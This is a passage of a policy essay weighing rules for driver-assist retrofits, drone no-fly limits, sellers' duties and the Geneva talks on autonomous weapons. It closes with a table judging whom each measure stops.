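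The effect of authentication on safety is uncertain. If the 2022 RAV4 in Louisiana had authenticated its steering commands, the comma device could not have steered it. The driver might then have paid more attention, or might have used Toyota's own lane centring and hit the same police car. Locking out retrofits saves lives only if they are more dangerous than what drivers would use instead, and nobody has measured that. Authentication will also spread slowly, because the average American car is more than 12 years old.

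The harm to lawful users is easier to see. A replacement steering unit needs the car's cryptographic keys to work, so an independent workshop may need the manufacturer's permission for an ordinary repair. Owners lose access to a $999 upgrade, and carmakers that sell their own hands-free driving, often by subscription, lose a competitor. Courts and lawmakers have limited carmakers' control in some places. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that carmakers may not add their own conditions to independent repairers' access to a car's diagnostic port. Since 2015, American copyright rules have allowed owners to bypass a car's software locks for repair or lawful modification, but carmakers don't have to help them.

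Security justifies checking the messages, but not refusing a key to everyone outside the company. A regulator could require carmakers to give access to kits that had passed an independent test, within limits that the steering unit enforced. Carmakers would object that every extra key could leak, and that an injured person would sue them no matter who made the kit. Both objections are reasonable, but they also suit a company that wants to avoid competition.

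### DJI and no-fly zones

For about a decade, DJI's drones would not take off or fly in certain places, such as around major airports, unless DJI had unlocked the zone for that pilot. DJI began relaxing these restrictions in Europe in 2024. In January 2025 it did the same in the United States, where it replaced its own zones with the aviation authority's maps and changed most of the blocks to warnings that the pilot can dismiss.

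DJI argued that the law makes the operator responsible, and that remote identification now lets authorities find offenders. It also had a practical argument, because fire crews and inspectors with official permission sometimes had to wait for a private company to let them fly. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, disagreed and said there was substantial evidence that automatic limits had made aviation safer.

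Four days before the announcement, a small drone hit an aircraft fighting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles and put a hole in its wing. The pilot had lost sight of the drone and later pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. The old system was still in force, so the collision is not evidence about the new one. But the pilot was the kind of person a built-in limit is for. He was not trying to hit an aircraft, and a drone that would not fly there would probably have been enough to prevent the collision.

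There seems to be no good public comparison of incidents before and after the change. Warnings probably work on pilots who did not know the rules but not on impatient ones. A reasonable compromise would be to keep blocking flights near airport runways and active emergencies, where hobby flights are almost never lawful, and use warnings elsewhere.

Such limits do not constrain armies. After DJI suspended business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, soldiers on both sides kept flying its drones.

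### Duties on sellers

A company such as Comma.ai is much easier to regulate than a volunteer developer known only by a username. A regulator could require any company selling a driver-assist kit to test it against stopped vehicles, build in driver monitoring, report crashes and correct defects. Ordinary defect law already requires most of this, but only after something has gone wrong.

The gap is the software that owners install afterwards. Comma.ai's device could pass every test with its official software and be running FrogPilot the same day. Two further duties on the seller would narrow the gap without banning forks. The first is to make the device keep a protected record of which software was running, which would have settled the main question about the Louisiana crash. The second is to lock only the safety board, which limits steering and braking commands, and leave the main computer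 open. Volunteers could still experiment with the driving network, but they would need a review before adding a new car, because the board's limits differ for each make.

Neither duty would make a fork brake for a parked lorry.

Drone-part sellers have a different problem, because they are trying to identify a few dangerous customers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a shop has 10,000 buyers, of whom five plan an attack, and its checks stop 60% of attackers but wrongly refuse 1% of everyone else. It would stop three attackers and turn away about 100 lawful customers. Many people would accept that result for explosives, but it is a bad one for flight controllers, because the three attackers can buy a similar board elsewhere the same day.

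### The Geneva talks

Rules on use forbid certain acts without restricting the hardware. The main forum for such rules on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols on particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so in practice each has a veto. They still agreed to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had come to rely on them.

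Under its previous mandate, the expert group on autonomous weapons of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) was only to "consider and formulate" elements of a possible instrument (CCW, 2025). In October 2026, the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed negotiating a draft protocol by 2028, and 163 countries voted for a related United Nations resolution, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

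The treaty's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ran into the early hours of Saturday the 21st. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about 2:00 on the last night the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 Russia's objections had weakened "negotiate" to "elaborate" and removed the prohibitions. Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, but the outcome is not in dispute.

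The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to work out an instrument by consensus. States will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing law of war already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support or are open to a binding instrument. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC (2026)).

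Drafting an instrument is formally more than formulating its elements, as the Swiss say, but the veto remains, and the two states that resisted a binding text can resist it again in 2028.

Supporters could instead write a treaty outside the CCW, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia, China and the United States joined neither. Such treaties can still change what members buy and what others consider acceptable, but they are weakest when members feel threatened. Five European countries near Russia gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the landmine treaty.

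A treaty would also have to define what it covers. Most definitions would probably include only self-targeting drones, which would leave out nearly all of the drones that now kill people in Ukraine.

### Law that already applies

An army may attack only military targets, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage it expects, and must take precautions to limit that harm. These rules apply whether a person or software steers the weapon. A court could judge the decision to send a drone to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia without examining the drone's code.

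The law has a gap when a person makes a defensible decision to use a weapon and its software then picks the wrong target. Suppose a commander sends a self-targeting drone to an area believed to contain only military vehicles, and it hits a bus. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and the commander did not intend to hit the bus. A prosecutor might show recklessness if the commander knew how often the software made mistakes, but not every court accepts recklessness as enough. A treaty could help close the gap by requiring armies to test such weapons and keep records.

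Enforcement is the larger problem. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for two Russian commanders over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity network. The court has no police and depends on states to make arrests.

Ordinary criminal law is easier to enforce, because the police can usually reach the suspect. Killing someone with a drone is murder whether or not an autopilot flew it, and US federal law also forbids civilians to arm a drone without permission. Drivers also remain responsible for a car on autopilot. After a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California in 2019 and killed two people, the driver pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received probation.

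### Who each measure stops

The table gives rough judgements, since nobody has measured these effects side by side.

| Measure | Careless owners | Criminals | Armed groups | States | Cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls and sanctions on parts | Hardly | Hardly | A little | Raise prices and cause delays | Moderate |
| US limits on foreign drones | Hardly | Hardly | Hardly | Reduce China's sales | High |
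| Authentication in cars | Strongly, in new cars | Some thefts and hacking | A little | A little | High |
| No-fly limits | Strongly | A little | Hardly | Hardly | Low, if exceptions are quick |
| Duties on kit sellers | Somewhat | Hardly | Hardly | Hardly | Low to moderate |
| Controls on explosives | No effect | Strongly | Somewhat, outside war zones | Hardly | Low |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | No effect | Hardly | Hardly | Those that join | Very low |
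| Criminal law and law of war | Somewhat | Somewhat | A little | A little | Very low |

Careless owners are probably the largest group and the easiest to influence, because they rarely try to remove a limit. A default that someone determined could defeat in an afternoon may still prevent most accidents. No-fly limits should therefore be judged by their effect on careless owners, though some critics call them pointless because criminals ignore them.

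Criminals and small armed groups put in more effort but have few people and little money. Controlling something they cannot easily make, such as a military explosive or a finished guidance module, hinders them more than controlling many parts that every electronics shop sells. A state that supplies such a group can defeat these controls with one shipment, so pressure on sponsors is also needed.

Controls can raise costs and cause delays for a state at war. Even a few months' delay could matter at the front, so Ukraine's allies have good reason to keep tracing parts and closing distributors that supply Russia, although many modules may still get through.

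The burden a control imposes is not proportional to its benefit. A ban on foreign drones affects every farmer and fire department that would have bought one, while a check at an explosives depot affects almost nobody.
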